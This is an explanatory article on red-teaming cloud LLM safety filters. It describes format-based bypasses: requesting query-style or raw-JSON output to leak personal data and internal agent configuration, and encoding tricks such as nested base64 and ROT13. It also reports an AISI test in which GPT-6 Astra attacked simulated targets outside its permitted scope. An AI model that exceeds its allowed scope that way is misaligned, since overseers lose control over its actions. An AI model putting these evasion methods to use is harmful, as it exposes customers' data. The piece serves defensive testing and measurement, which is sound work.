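# Red-teaming managed AI safety filters against format-based attacks

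## What a managed safety filter does and how testing it differs from testing the model

A managed safety filter is a screening service that a cloud provider runs and a customer configures. It checks the text going into and coming out of a language model, and blocks or masks whatever the customer's settings cover. Amazon and Microsoft both sell such filters alongside the models they host, and many in the industry call them guardrails. A bank adding a chat assistant to its website can turn on a filter without training anything, and the provider can later improve the filter without changing the model.

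Security firms red-team these filters, deliberately attacking the system to find its faults before somebody hostile does. In much of this work, the tester keeps the meaning of a request or an answer but changes its spelling, encoding or layout. If prohibited material then reaches the user, the fault may lie in the filter, in the model, or in the way the customer connected the two, and a test of one is weak evidence about the others.

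### The path of a request

Suppose a bank runs an assistant that answers questions about accounts, using a model it rents from a cloud provider. When a customer types a question, the bank's software inserts it into a longer prompt and sends that to the model. The longer prompt starts with the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions on the assistant's purpose, its tone and what to avoid) and may also include account records or help pages.

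The input filter checks the customer's text before the model receives it, and the bank chooses what happens when the filter finds a match. The filter can block the request, so that the model never answers and the customer sees a message the bank wrote in advance. For personally identifiable information (PII), it can mask the match instead. According to *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters*, part of Amazon Web Services' documentation for Bedrock Guardrails, masking replaces the item with a label that gives only its type, such as "name" or "email", and lets the rest of the text through. The bank can also set the filter to detection only, so that it reports the match and changes nothing.

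A request that gets past the input filter goes to the model, which writes an answer or declines to. The output filter checks that answer before the customer sees it. Amazon's personal-data filter has separate settings for input and output, so the bank can let customers enter their own email addresses and still mask every address the model writes back.

That is the whole path for a simple chat assistant, but many assistants now also call tools that look up a record, write a file or send a message, and the filter may not cover that traffic. AWS warns that its personal-data filter does not check what the model writes into a tool call or the result that the application returns to the model. If the model passes a customer's email address to a tool that writes a file, the address goes into the file unmasked. A tester who watches only the chat window will miss this. They will also miss any personal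 data in the bank's own logs, which, when logging is switched on, keep the original request whatever the filter did to it.

### Filters, refusals and rules

Providers bundle several filters into one product. Content-moderation filters look for hate speech, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Prompt-attack filters look for attempts to manipulate the model. Sensitive-information filters look for names, card numbers, passwords and company secrets. Customers can add their own lists of banned words and topics, and some services also check an answer against its source documents. This breakdown largely follows *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, a comparison by Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, which sells its own AI security products.

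AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* further divides the prompt-attack group into three kinds, which is useful because each has a different target. A jailbreak is an attempt to get past the safety behaviour built into the model, a prompt injection is an attempt to override the developer's instructions, and prompt leakage is an attempt to extract those instructions or other confidential settings.

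The filter is not the only defence, and from the outside the defences can look the same. A customer who reads "I can't help with that" cannot tell whether it is the filter's stock message or a refusal the model learned in training, where developers use methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (roughly, rewarding the kinds of answers that people rate well) to make it decline certain requests. Unit 42 distinguishes the two by where they act, since training shapes how the model itself behaves, while a filter sits outside the model and leaves that behaviour unchanged. The bank can adjust its filter the same day but cannot adjust the model's training, though it can rent a different model.

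The model may instead be following a rule in its system prompt, such as an instruction to discuss only banking. No separate program enforces that rule. The model receives the rule and the customer's message as parts of one text and may follow the message instead of the rule, which is why prompt injection is possible. A tester who talks the assistant out of a system-prompt rule has learned something about the model but nothing about the filter, unless the bank had also configured the filter to enforce the same restriction.

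### Changing the form and keeping the meaning

A format-based attack tries to pass a filter by changing how content appears while keeping its meaning recoverable. The tester can disguise a request so that the input filter doesn't detect it but the model can still interpret it. The tester can also request an answer in an unusual format, so that the output filter doesn't flag it and the reader can turn the answer back into plain text.

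Format-based attacks on both inputs and outputs work because the recipient can do more to decode the text than the filter can. The filter has to classify the characters as they appear, usually in a fraction of a second. On the input side, the recipient is a language model, which is good at reading damaged or disguised text. On the output side, it is a person, who can use as much time and software as they like to decode the answer.

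Amazon's documentation gives a fair idea of how much the filter that the security firm NR Labs chose for its assessment depends on form when it looks for personal data. The filter has two parts. The first is a machine-learning detector, which AWS calls probabilistic and context-dependent. AWS advises customers not to send it single words or short phrases, because a string of digits might be an encryption key or a user ID depending on the words around it. The second is a set of regular expressions, patterns that the customer writes to catch things like booking numbers. If the words around a booking number are removed, the detector has less to go on, and if the number no longer fits the pattern, the regular expression doesn't match it, though a human reader may still recover the number in both cases.

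Providers do extend their filters to handle this. AWS states that its detector works in program code as well as ordinary prose, and that it can find personal data in comments, variable names and string literals. An independent tester would want to measure how well it works in code, but good results there would not show that it works in other contexts.

The attacker also has to keep the request readable to the model, because a request that is disguised too heavily gets past the filter but achieves nothing. An attack on the output filter needs a model that can write the odd format accurately, and the instruction to use that format has to get past the input filter first. If a provider blocked every strange format, it would also block harmless messages, since programmers paste code, translators mix alphabets, and people paste in tables that have lost their columns. These blocked messages are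 false positives, and customers who meet too many of them will turn the filter down or off.

### Where the tester connects

A tester can send text straight to the filter, straight to the model, or through the finished application. The same request may succeed in one of these tests and fail in another.

| | Filter-only test | Model-only test | End-to-end test |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the tester can reach | The filter's own interface, with no model behind it | The model, with the filters switched off | The deployed application, as a user meets it |
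| What counts as a successful attack | The filter allows text that it should stop | The model writes prohibited content or takes a prohibited action | Prohibited content reaches the user |
| Who can repair the fault | The provider, by improving the detector; the customer, by changing settings | The model's developer, by further training; the customer can only reword the system prompt or change models | Whoever controls the layer that failed, once somebody has worked out which it was |

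In a filter-only test, a tester can put thousands of texts through the filter in an afternoon, but a text that gets past it may be one that no model would act on. In an end-to-end test, success means that the attack got past the filter and the model acted on it, but a failed attack doesn't show which of the two stopped it. If the filter missed the attack and the model refused it, the bank is relying on a defence that it does not control and that may change with the next model.

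Amazon's own test facility falls between filter-only and end-to-end testing. According to AWS's *Test your guardrail*, the customer picks a guardrail and a model, types a prompt, and gets back the final response and a count of violations. A trace lists which filters matched the prompt, which matched the answer, and the action taken on each, with a confidence level for content filters. Through the programming interface, the trace also includes the model output that the guardrail blocked. A black-box tester, who sees only inputs and outputs, does not get this trace. However, the test window does not reproduce the bank's account records or tools, so a clean result there does not show that the application is safe.

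Model-only tests are harder for outsiders to arrange because they need the developer to switch off the filters. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, describes itself as a "trusted testing partner" that can disable developers' filters to find out what the underlying model can do. It tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, this way before the public release and published the results on 28 September 2026.

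AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) examines whether the model, when asked to complete a cybersecurity exercise, also attacks targets outside the exercise. AISI turned off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block this kind of activity, to measure what the model attempts without them. It ran the exercises with Petri, a tool in which other language models simulate the entire environment, so the attacks touched no real system.

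Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, meaning an attack on software that other people's systems depend on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. AISI then reworded the task to limit it explicitly to a list of local systems, but GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed an attack on targets on the simulated internet. It also often asked for permission first, received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated that as a yes. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to rely on a system-prompt rule, because even a clearer written restriction did not always hold.

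The 29.2% figure provides little direct evidence of how GPT-6 Astra behaves in public use. AISI had removed OpenAI's standard safeguards, which exist to block this behaviour, and the test did not measure how well they do so. AISI gives a different limitation as the main one, that the model may have behaved differently if it noticed signs of a simulation. The figure also counts attacks that the model made on its own initiative, whereas a test of a chat filter normally measures how often the model goes along with a prohibited request, so one result cannot be used in place of the other. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which covers a separate test of hacking ability also run without safeguards, states that its results do not reflect performance with safeguards engaged.

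### The arithmetic of a leak

For a prohibited answer to reach the user of a chat assistant, the request has to pass the input filter, the model has to comply, and the answer has to pass the output filter. The probability of all this is a product:

P(leak) = P(input passes) × P(model complies | input passes) × P(output passes | input passes and model complies)

The vertical bar means "given that". "Passes" means that the prohibited content gets through in usable form, so an answer with the sensitive parts masked does not count as passing.

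In a hypothetical test, a tester sends 1,000 prohibited requests. The input filter lets 100 through (10%). The model complies with 20 of those (20%) and refuses the other 80. The output filter lets 10 of the 20 answers through (50%), so 1% of the original requests produce an answer that reaches the user (10% × 20% × 50%).

Now the tester asks for the answers in a format that the output filter cannot recognise. The last rate goes from 50% to 100%, all 20 answers get out, and the leak rate doubles to 2%, although the input filter and the model are no worse than before. The change could not do more than double the leaks, because the output filter was already missing half of the plain answers. If it had been missing only 5% of them, the same change would have multiplied the leaks by twenty. The better a customer's output filter performs on plain text, the more a change of format can increase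 the leaks.

The doubling also assumes that the new request passes the earlier stages as often as the old one, which it may not. If the instruction to use a strange format causes the input filter to pass only 5% of requests instead of 10%, the product is 5% × 20% × 100% = 1%, so the attacker does no better than before.

The three rates can't be measured in separate tests and then multiplied, because the requests that get past an input filter are not a random sample of the requests people send. They have whatever property got them through the filter, and that property may also affect how the model responds. A request that hides its purpose well enough to pass the filter may also get past the model's trained refusals, in which case the model complies with more of the requests that reach it than it would with requests in general. A heavily garbled request may pass the filter but be too garbled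 for the model to interpret, in which case the model complies with fewer.

Multiplying the rates from separate tests can give the wrong leak rate. Suppose three separate tests on the same 1,000 requests give the same percentages as before. The input filter passes 100 requests, the model without filters complies with 200, and the output filter passes 100 of those 200 answers. Multiplying these rates gives a leak rate of 1%. But if the model complies with all 100 requests that pass the input filter, and the output filter misses all 100 answers, the leak rate is 10%. If the model refuses all 100, nothing leaks. The separate rates are therefore compatible with any leak rate from zero to 10%.

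Testers can address this by running the same requests through the assembled system, recording the result at every layer, and counting at each stage only the cases that reached it. In Unit 42's comparison, no platform's output filter blocked more than two responses to 123 malicious prompts, but in many cases the model had already refused, leaving the filter nothing to catch. It would therefore be wrong to divide by all 123 prompts and report a miss rate of 98% or more.

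Counting this way takes many requests. In the invented case, 1,000 requests leave only 20 answers for the output filter to check, and if it misses ten of them, the 95% confidence interval for its true miss rate runs from about 27% to 73%. A tester can get a much narrower interval by feeding the filter a large stock of ready-made harmful answers, but that interval applies only to the stock, which may be quite different from the answers this model writes to requests that pass this input filter.

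### Settings that change the result

All of this assumes that the filter is looking at the text. Sometimes it is not, and Amazon's documentation contains a good example.

A prompt-attack filter has to distinguish attacks from legitimate instructions that look like them. The bank's developer tells the model in the system prompt that it is a banking assistant, and an attacker tells it in a message that it is an expert in something else. A filter that checked both could easily flag the bank's own instructions. Amazon therefore has the developer put tags around the user's text, and the filter evaluates only what is inside them. AWS tells developers that they must always do this with two of the calls an application can use to reach a model, InvokeModel and InvokeModelWithResponseStream (which returns the answer in pieces). If they leave the tags out of these calls, the service does not check the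 prompt for prompt attacks.

Suppose a bank sets the prompt-attack filter to its highest strength but forgets the tags. A tester sends 500 disguised attacks and the filter stops none of them. Reporting that the filter missed 500 out of 500 would be accurate but misleading, because the detector never examined them. Undisguised attacks would have passed too. A tester can catch this problem by sending a few undisguised attacks first and, if they pass, checking the configuration before drawing any conclusion about formats. Here the bank has to make the fix, which probably takes a few lines of code, and Amazon doesn't need to retrain anything.

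A tester can also make the opposite mistake. If he sets up his own copy of the service, follows the instructions and adds the tags, he may get an excellent result that doesn't hold for the bank's application. The trace can help catch the discrepancy because it shows the number of guarded characters beside the total for the text. In a tagged application, the guarded count is normally somewhat lower than the total because the system prompt is deliberately left unchecked, but a guarded count of zero would be alarming.

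Other settings affect test results less obviously. A prompt-attack filter in detection-only mode reports an attack but lets it through, so a tester who counts detections will publish a different success rate from one who counts blocked requests. Amazon offers its check for prompt leakage only in the "Standard" tier of the service, so a filter on the "Classic" tier that fails a leakage test does so because the tier lacks the check. The names of strength levels can also mislead. On Amazon's scale "High" means the most filtering, but Unit 42 notes that the strictest setting is commonly called "Low", for low tolerance of risk. A published result for a filter "set to high" is close to meaningless unless the tester says which convention applies.

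The tester also needs to know which copy of the filter the application is using. Amazon gives each guardrail an editable working draft and lets the customer save versions of it that can't be changed. The test window uses the draft unless somebody selects another version. Editing the draft or saving a new version doesn't affect the live application until the customer sets the application to use a new version. A bank can therefore correct a fault in the draft, see the attack fail in the test window, and still be using the old filter in its live application.

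## NR Labs and the personal-data filter in Amazon Bedrock

On 1 July 2025, Nathan Kirk of the cybersecurity consultancy NR Labs gave a talk at fwd:cloudsec, a cloud security conference, about getting personal data past Amazon's sensitive-information filter. He told the model to return the data in the style of a database query, which changed the data enough for the filter to let it through.

### The evidence from the talk

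In the abstract of the talk *Bypassing AI Security Controls with Prompt Formatting*, Kirk (2025) calls the technique "prompt formatting" and claims that it worked reliably. According to Conference Intel's AI-written summary, also titled *Bypassing AI Security Controls with Prompt Formatting*, Kirk demonstrated the attack live on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The summary says he extracted names from a knowledge base (documents the application searches for material to give the model) that the filter was supposed to protect.

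The abstract does not define success. Kirk evidently means that personal data the filter should have stopped reached the user in a form the user could read or reconstruct, which makes this an end-to-end test. Assessors might still disagree about whether recovering only part of a surname counts as a success.

Kirk's abstract also omits the number of attempts, the number of names in the knowledge base and the filter's settings, so readers can't convert "reliably" into an attack success rate. One working counterexample is still enough to show a bank that the filter isn't a guarantee. But the result doesn't show how Amazon's filter compares with another provider's, or whether a later version is better. For that, a tester would need to publish how often the filter caught the same names, under the same settings, when the user asked for them in plain prose.

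The attack works only if the model complies. It would plausibly comply because the developer has connected it to the data, and users often have good reasons to ask for data in a particular layout. Conference Intel distinguishes this from prompt injection because the request changes only the structure of the answer.

### The comparison with web firewalls

Kirk, who has tested web applications for much of his career, compares the technique with evading a web application firewall (WAF), which inspects requests before they reach a website. AWS's *Safeguard your generative AI workloads from prompt injections* lists things a customer might have a WAF look for, including very long inputs, known malicious strings and attempts at SQL injection. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field meant for ordinary text, and the website's database runs them. The firewall checks the request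 against its rules, but the database interprets it, and the database will usually accept many versions of a command that do the same thing. An attacker who finds a version that the rules don't cover gets past the firewall.

The comparison with firewall evasion is a good one, though Kirk's technique disguises the output rather than the input. To evade a firewall, the attacker also has to devise and write the disguise himself. Here the model does the rewriting on request, so trying another format takes one more sentence of ordinary English.

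Web developers learned long ago not to rely on a firewall to stop SQL injection. The standard fix is the parameterised query, in which the application sends the command and the user's text to the database separately, so the text never runs as a command however the attacker writes it. AWS offers prompt templates, which confine the user's text to fixed slots in a longer prompt, as a similar technique for language models. A template would probably do little to stop Kirk's technique, because a request for data in a particular format fits in the slot like any other question.

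### Why the detector depends on form

AWS's definitions for the filter include some kinds of personal data with a fixed format and others with almost none. A UK National Insurance number has two letters, six digits and a final letter. A Canadian Social Insurance Number has nine digits, and a simple calculation shows whether it is valid. Names have no such structure, so the detector needs the surrounding words to identify them. It should recognise "Jane Doe" as a name, but not in "Jane Doe Street", which counts as an address, or in the name of an organisation. To count as an address, text must include more than a city or a country, and an age must include a unit of time as well as a number.

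These conditions are sensible because without them the filter might mask every 40 on a bank statement as an age and every mention of Paris as an address. But an answer can reveal a personal fact without meeting them. Someone who asks for a list of customers knows that the entries are customers, even if nothing in the answer indicates it. The detector can use only the context in the text it checks, and a terse, query-style answer may contain very little.

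Customers can add their own patterns, but these depend on form even more. They also can't use lookaround, which makes a pattern match only when certain text comes before or after it. Suppose a bank wants to mask four-digit staff codes that follow the word "staff". Without lookaround, it has to mask the word too, or else mask every four-digit number, including years.

### Blocking and masking

If the detector recognises no personal data, the user receives the full answer, whichever action the customer has chosen. If it recognises only some of the data, blocking withholds the whole answer, while masking removes the recognised items and leaves the rest. AWS suggests blocking for assistants that answer general questions from public documents, and masking for tasks such as summarising customer-service conversations, where a summary is still useful without the names.

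Suppose an answer contains 20 names in an odd layout, and the detector misses 90% of names in that layout. If the filter masks names, about 18 reach the user. If it blocks answers, recognising one name stops all 20, so the answer gets through only 12% of the time (0.9^20) if the misses are independent. They probably aren't, because the same layout affects every name, and a detector that misses one is likely to miss the rest. Blocking also loses its advantage when an answer contains only one name. Testers should therefore state whether the filter was set to mask or block, and count leaked names as well as leaked answers.

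Masked data can also leak through the trace, a report that the filter returns to the application. AWS notes that the trace contains the original value of each item the filter detected, so that the application can use it. A developer who shows the trace to users, or saves it where many colleagues can read it, exposes those values.

### A rule in the system prompt

NR Labs wrote a system prompt to help Amazon's customers block the technique. The abstract doesn't include the prompt's text, but presumably it tells the model not to restructure personal data. Such a rule is useful because the model receives the request to change the layout and can recognise it in many wordings. Customers can also add the rule in minutes, without waiting for Amazon to improve the detector.

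However, the model may not follow the rule. AWS warns that system prompts "don't provide absolute control". According to Conference Intel, the defence failed when Kirk demonstrated it live, and the site's AI-written review calls this the most honest and informative moment of the talk. An automated summary is weak evidence of what happened, and even if it is right, one failure doesn't show how often the rule fails. A customer could measure that by sending the same requests many times with and without the rule, and could also check how many ordinary formatting requests the model refuses once the rule is added.

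Adding the rule also changes what counts as an attack. If the developer has given no instructions about layout, a request for a particular layout doesn't override anything, so a prompt-attack filter that doesn't flag it is working as described. Once the developer adds a rule like NR Labs', the same request contradicts an instruction. The filter may still miss it, because in a tagged application it evaluates only the user's text, and the rule is outside the tags.

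### Amazon's guidance on encoded content

Three and a half months after the talk, Amazon published advice on a related problem. *Protect your generative AI applications against encoding-based attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, which AWS News (2025) dates to 16 October 2025, covers attacks that use encodings such as base64, hexadecimal, ROT13 and Morse code. An encoding rewrites text by a fixed rule, and anyone who knows the rule can reverse it. ROT13, for example, moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. Conference Intel describes Kirk as the co-author of a blog post with AWS but doesn't name the post, and neither Conference Intel nor Amazon connects his talk with the October guidance.

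Amazon's first recommendation is to let encoded requests through and check the model's answer. If a user encodes a harmful question and the model answers in plain language, the output filter can check that answer like any other, whatever the encoding of the question.

Amazon gives several reasons for not decoding every request before filtering it. Users can nest encodings, for example by putting text through ROT13, then hexadecimal, then base64, and they can place an encoded passage inside an ordinary message. The four encodings that AWS names can be combined in 84 sequences of up to three layers (4 + 16 + 64), and the filter would have to find the encoded passage before trying any of them. Decoding requests in real time would take computing power. It would also produce false positives, because product codes, technical documents and program code contain strings that look encoded.

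Checking the answer fails if the answer is encoded too, so Amazon's second layer is a prompt-attack filter that blocks requests for encoded answers. AWS offers this detection in the Standard tier, which requires cross-Region inference, so Amazon may process the text in a different geographical region from the one where the customer set up the service. That could rule it out for customers who must keep all processing in one region. The two layers also need testing together, because the first deliberately lets encoded requests through and the second has to recognise what a request is asking for.

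The third layer is optional. A customer can write a "denied topic", which describes content the filter should block. The topic can cover encoded text in general or a specific encoding, and the customer can apply it to both requests and answers. Amazon recommends considering this for high-security environments.

The number of harmless messages such a ban blocks depends on who uses the assistant. Suppose a software company's assistant receives 100,000 messages a day. Of these, 2,000 contain something that looks encoded, and 10 of those 2,000 are attacks. A ban that catches all 2,000 stops the 10 attacks but also blocks 1,990 harmless messages, so 99.5% of its blocks are false positives. A bank whose customers almost never paste in such strings might get the same protection while blocking only a few harmless messages.

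To find out where they stand, AWS advises customers to build a test set containing:

- legitimate content that happens to look encoded
- text in various encodings
- messages that mix encoded passages with ordinary language
- edge cases from the customer's own field

This list is sensible, particularly because it starts with harmless material, which testers looking for bypasses tend to neglect. The harmless cases need a separate score, because a filter that blocks everything would have 90% overall accuracy on a test of 900 attacks and 100 harmless messages. Amazon doesn't suggest group sizes or acceptable error rates, and the post contains no measured results for any of the three layers.

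### Whether the guidance covers restructured data

AWS presents its approach as protecting sensitive-information policies as well as content filters and denied topics, but it would probably not have stopped Kirk. The first layer relies on the output filter to recognise prohibited material in the answer, and Kirk found that the filter did not recognise it.

The second layer might help if a filter that detects requests for encoded answers also detects requests for restructured ones, but Amazon doesn't claim that it does. Encoded text usually looks nothing like ordinary writing, and few bank customers have a reason to ask for it. Restructured data, however, can consist of ordinary words and numbers in an unusual arrangement, and a request for it is hard to distinguish from a customer's request to see transactions in columns.

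A customer could write a denied topic for query-style answers, although Amazon's examples cover only encodings. That ban might cause very few problems in a bank's public chat assistant, but it would block much of what an assistant that helps programmers write database queries is for.

Amazon's test set would need more cases to measure this weakness. The customer could put invented personal records into several layouts, and include the same records in plain prose and harmless data in the same layouts for comparison. The prose version shows whether the filter detects the records at all, and the harmless data shows whether the layout alone triggers it. The customer can test the filter alone on all of these cases with ApplyGuardrail, an AWS interface that checks text without calling a model.

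Amazon may have improved the detector since July 2025, but its documentation gives little indication either way. AWS's opening description of the filter was the same in March and September 2026, but Amazon can retrain a detector without changing its description. In the September version, AWS also promises detection in "hybrid content", which could well include query-style answers. A retest would have to repeat Kirk's cases under the same settings and add new ones of the same kind, because a provider can fix the examples that a researcher shows on stage without fixing the general weakness.

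### Keeping the data from the model

Customers can also protect personal data in ways that don't depend on the layout of an answer, and these come closer to what parameterised queries did for SQL injection. One is to remove the data before it enters the knowledge base. AWS describes a process in which software redacts the documents, then Amazon Macie, a service that finds sensitive data in storage, checks them for any that remains. A person reviews the documents Macie flags, and only cleared documents enter the knowledge base. Macie can miss things too, but it checks documents in their original layout, which a user of the assistant can't change.

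Redaction doesn't suit a bank whose staff need to see the names. The bank can instead limit what the assistant retrieves according to who is asking. AWS recommends tying access to the user's verified identity. In its example, an employee persuades an assistant to treat him as an executive, but the assistant still can't produce the executives' planning documents because his account has no permission to read them. The bank may still want the filter, because these limits don't stop an employee who has permission to use the records for one purpose from extracting them for another.

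Extracting a large knowledge base may also take many requests, and AWS recommends limiting how fast users can send them and monitoring the logs for sudden changes in what users ask. CloudTrail, Amazon's record of calls to its services, shows changes to a guardrail's configuration but not the text of conversations, so the bank also needs the model invocation logs to monitor what users ask and to find out which names leaked.

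## Quarkslab's test of a customer-support assistant

*I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026) describes a red-team exercise by the security firm Quarkslab on a client's customer-support assistant. The testers failed 130 times to extract internal information before getting some on attempt 131. They had just stopped asking the assistant about itself and started specifying the format of its answers.

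The technique resembles Kirk's, but the client relied on a system-prompt rule alongside a safety classifier rather than a cloud provider's filter, so the leak is not evidence about Amazon's filter or competing ones. The account is useful here mainly because it includes the failures. El Yadini gives enough of the count to work out how much a client can learn from 130 failures, while Kirk's abstract doesn't give the number of attempts.

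### What came out and what held

The assistant was in pre-production, so the client could still fix it before launch. It ran on LangChain, an open-source framework for connecting a language model to other software. The testers guessed this from the LangChain prefix on the run identifiers in its answers. A LangChain application can give the model tools to call and documents to search, or divide the work among several agents, each with its own instructions. In this assistant, a router passed each message to an agent.

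The assistant refused every direct question about itself, and its system prompt never came out. The testers did obtain:

- the router and the agents behind it, with their configuration
- the tools the agents could call, and the arguments they sent to them
- the output of the safety classifier, a program that labels messages by risk
- retrieved documents with their metadata, including internal procedures for support staff

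El Yadini illustrates the technique with a question about an insurance claim, asked twice. The assistant gives an ordinary answer when asked for prose, but returns the tool's raw output when asked for raw JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data. The model presumably had the whole record both times, because it needed the record to answer. To write prose, it selects what the customer wants to know from the record, whereas copying the record also includes everything else the tool returned.

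Some of these leaks are more serious than others. The agents' names do little harm alone, though an attacker can use them to decide what to ask about next. The classifier's output is probably more valuable. An outsider normally can't see how a filter scored a message, but someone who can read the label on each attempt can keep rewording until the label changes. The staff procedures could also help a fraudster learn which answers will satisfy a support agent.

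### The failed attempts

All of the first 129 attempts asked the assistant to reveal something about itself. El Yadini sorts them into six technique families:

- ordinary questions with a question about the assistant attached
- planted display preferences and rules for a footer
- requests in plain, blended, disguised or role-playing form
- tricks for making a model repeat its instructions
- forged debugging output
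- forged results from tools

None of the attacks worked. El Yadini records refusals for five families and "no leak" for the display preferences. The two results differ slightly, because an assistant can answer the harmless part of a message and ignore the rest. A tester who counts only refusals would miss this outcome.

With attempt 130, the testers started a seventh family, which imposed a format on the answer and asked for no information about the assistant. That attempt also failed. Attempt 131 was only the second in that family.

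The testers stopped asking about the assistant and started dictating the layout at the same time, so this comparison can't show whether the format made the difference. Some of the older tricks for extracting the system prompt also used format, and they failed. Perhaps layout works only on information that the model doesn't treat as secret, such as a tool's record of a claim. The paired question about the claim is a better test because only the format changes, although a single pair can't show how often the change matters. Settling this would require asking for both kinds of information in both layouts, many times each.

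### From an odd answer to a finding

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same message can produce either a refusal or a leak. El Yadini warns that a successful attack may not succeed again when the tester repeats it, and that another may get through only after a couple of failures.

The testers therefore combined automation with manual work. They used PyRIT, an open-source red-teaming tool from Microsoft, to send series of prompts and hold multi-turn conversations, and they inspected the responses for signs of misbehaviour. When an attack looked promising, they replayed it by hand in Burp Repeater, a tool for editing and resending single web requests, using fresh sessions until they could reproduce the result reliably. A small script was then enough to collect the knowledge base one subject at a time.

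Quarkslab had tested an earlier client's medical assistant in much the same way, running a ready-made set of attacks and then examining the answers. The testers noticed that the assistant's chat window displayed an image they had told the model to include. A program that searched only for secrets might have missed this, but it led the testers to a chain of faults that let them take control of an administrator's account.

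Manual inspection matters because a keyword check can count a failed attack as a success. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports an experiment with 50 harmful goals and 100 attempts at each. The keyword check looked for a list of refusal phrases and gave a success rate of 100%, because at least one answer for every goal contained none of them. Some of those answers were incoherent text containing words from the request, and manual inspection reduced the rate to about 42%.

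Leaks of internal information pose a similar problem, because a model asked for a configuration file can invent a convincing one. If the same agent names appear in several fresh sessions, the model is less likely to have invented them, though only the client can check them against the real configuration. A fresh session also removes the tester's earlier messages. This matters especially after attacks with forged debugging output or tool results, since the model may repeat the forgery and the tester may mistake it for a leak.

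However, insisting on reliable reproduction can lead testers to discard real leaks. If a leak occurs in 10% of attempts, five replays will all fail 59% of the time (0.9^5). An attacker who needs a staff procedure only has to obtain it once, so it would be better to report a leak that didn't recur, along with the number of replays, than to leave it out.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the chances of another. The chance that all 200 fail is 0.99^200, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one success is:

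1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87%

An assistant that refuses 99 times in 100 will probably leak to anyone willing to send 200 messages. A single refusal is weak evidence that an assistant is secure, since even one that leaks half the time will refuse the other half.

The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. If a scanner wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers as leaks, a series of 200 harmless answers has an 87% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Testers therefore have more need to replay findings from longer automated series.

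If the true success rate is p, the chance of 130 straight failures is (1 − p)^130. At a success rate of 1%, that chance is 27%, so 130 failures would be unsurprising. It falls to 5% when p is about 2.3%, which is the 95% upper bound on the success rate. Higher rates are hard to reconcile with the failures, but any lower rate, including zero, remains plausible.

| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance that an attack with a 1% success rate would have worked at least once |
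|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 1% |
| 20 | 14% | 18% |
| 130 | 2.3% | 73% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 87% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 95% |

When no patient has had a particular side effect, drug researchers estimate this bound by dividing three by the number of patients, a shortcut called the "rule of three". For 130 attempts it gives 3/130, again about 2.3%. The shortcut works only for 95% confidence, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a formula that allows other levels. At 99% confidence, the bound after 130 failures rises to about 3.5%.

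*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises that when a trial reports no side effects, readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, as well as how many patients they studied. The same caution applies to red-teaming. The 2.3% bound assumes that the testers would have noticed any leak. If they had read only the chat window while the assistant was putting internal data somewhere else, some of the 130 apparent failures could have been successful attacks.

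Repetition also distorts comparisons between attacks. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines an earlier study that reported an attack success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. The study collected 392 answers per request for its own method but only one for the rival. An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts, so the two percentages measure different things.

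The same researchers, all at Microsoft, then tested repetition alone. They sent each of 160 requests from another study, unchanged, to Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times, at a setting that made its answers unusually random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best of 17 specialised attacks in the other study had reached 88% on that model, though the two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. A tester who claims a new technique works should show that it beats sending the plain request the same number of times.

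### When the chance is not the same each time

The 87% figure depends on every attempt having the same independent 1% chance of success, and real attempts rarely do. Suppose half of all requests succeed 2% of the time and the other half never succeed, so the average is still 1%. An attacker who picks a new request at random for each of 200 attempts still has an 87% chance of at least one success. But an attacker who repeats one randomly chosen request 200 times has only a 49% chance, because half of the requests never succeed. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) separates these two cases for the same reason and treats the success rate as varying between requests.

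This variation can slow progress over a long series, because the easy requests succeed early and the harder ones remain. With a fixed 1% chance, every 69 further attempts halve the probability that the attacker has not yet succeeded. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) discusses jailbreak experiments in which the average over many requests followed a power law instead. Once most requests have succeeded, halving the share that has not yet succeeded takes a constant multiple of the attempts so far. If going from 100 attempts to 400 halves that share, halving it again means reaching 1,600.

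A tester can't safely extrapolate from a short series to a long one by assuming a single rate. A report to a client should also state whether the tester sent one message 200 times or 200 different messages, because these are different tests.

### Reporting by technique family

After attempt 129, the testers could have told the client that the success rate was probably below 2.3%. That estimate would have been sound for further attempts of the same kinds in the same proportions. Two attempts later, they got a leak by trying a different kind of attack.

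The earlier failures had no bearing on the seventh family. A thousand more attempts with forged tool results would have lowered the bound for that type of attack to a fraction of a percent, but the client would have been just as exposed to the seventh family. The best reason to report results by family is that a pooled figure mixes attacks the assistant resists with attacks it doesn't, in proportions the tester chose.

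Reporting results by family also shows how little evidence there is for each one. El Yadini's table gives results but no counts. If the testers divided the 129 attempts evenly, each family had 21 or 22, and the upper bound for each is about 13%. The rule of three applies to subgroups too, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for patients grouped by age or sex. A client who reads "refused" beside a family might well assume that the assistant is safe against it, but 21 or 22 attempts would have given the testers only about a one-in-five chance of finding an attack that works 1% of the time.

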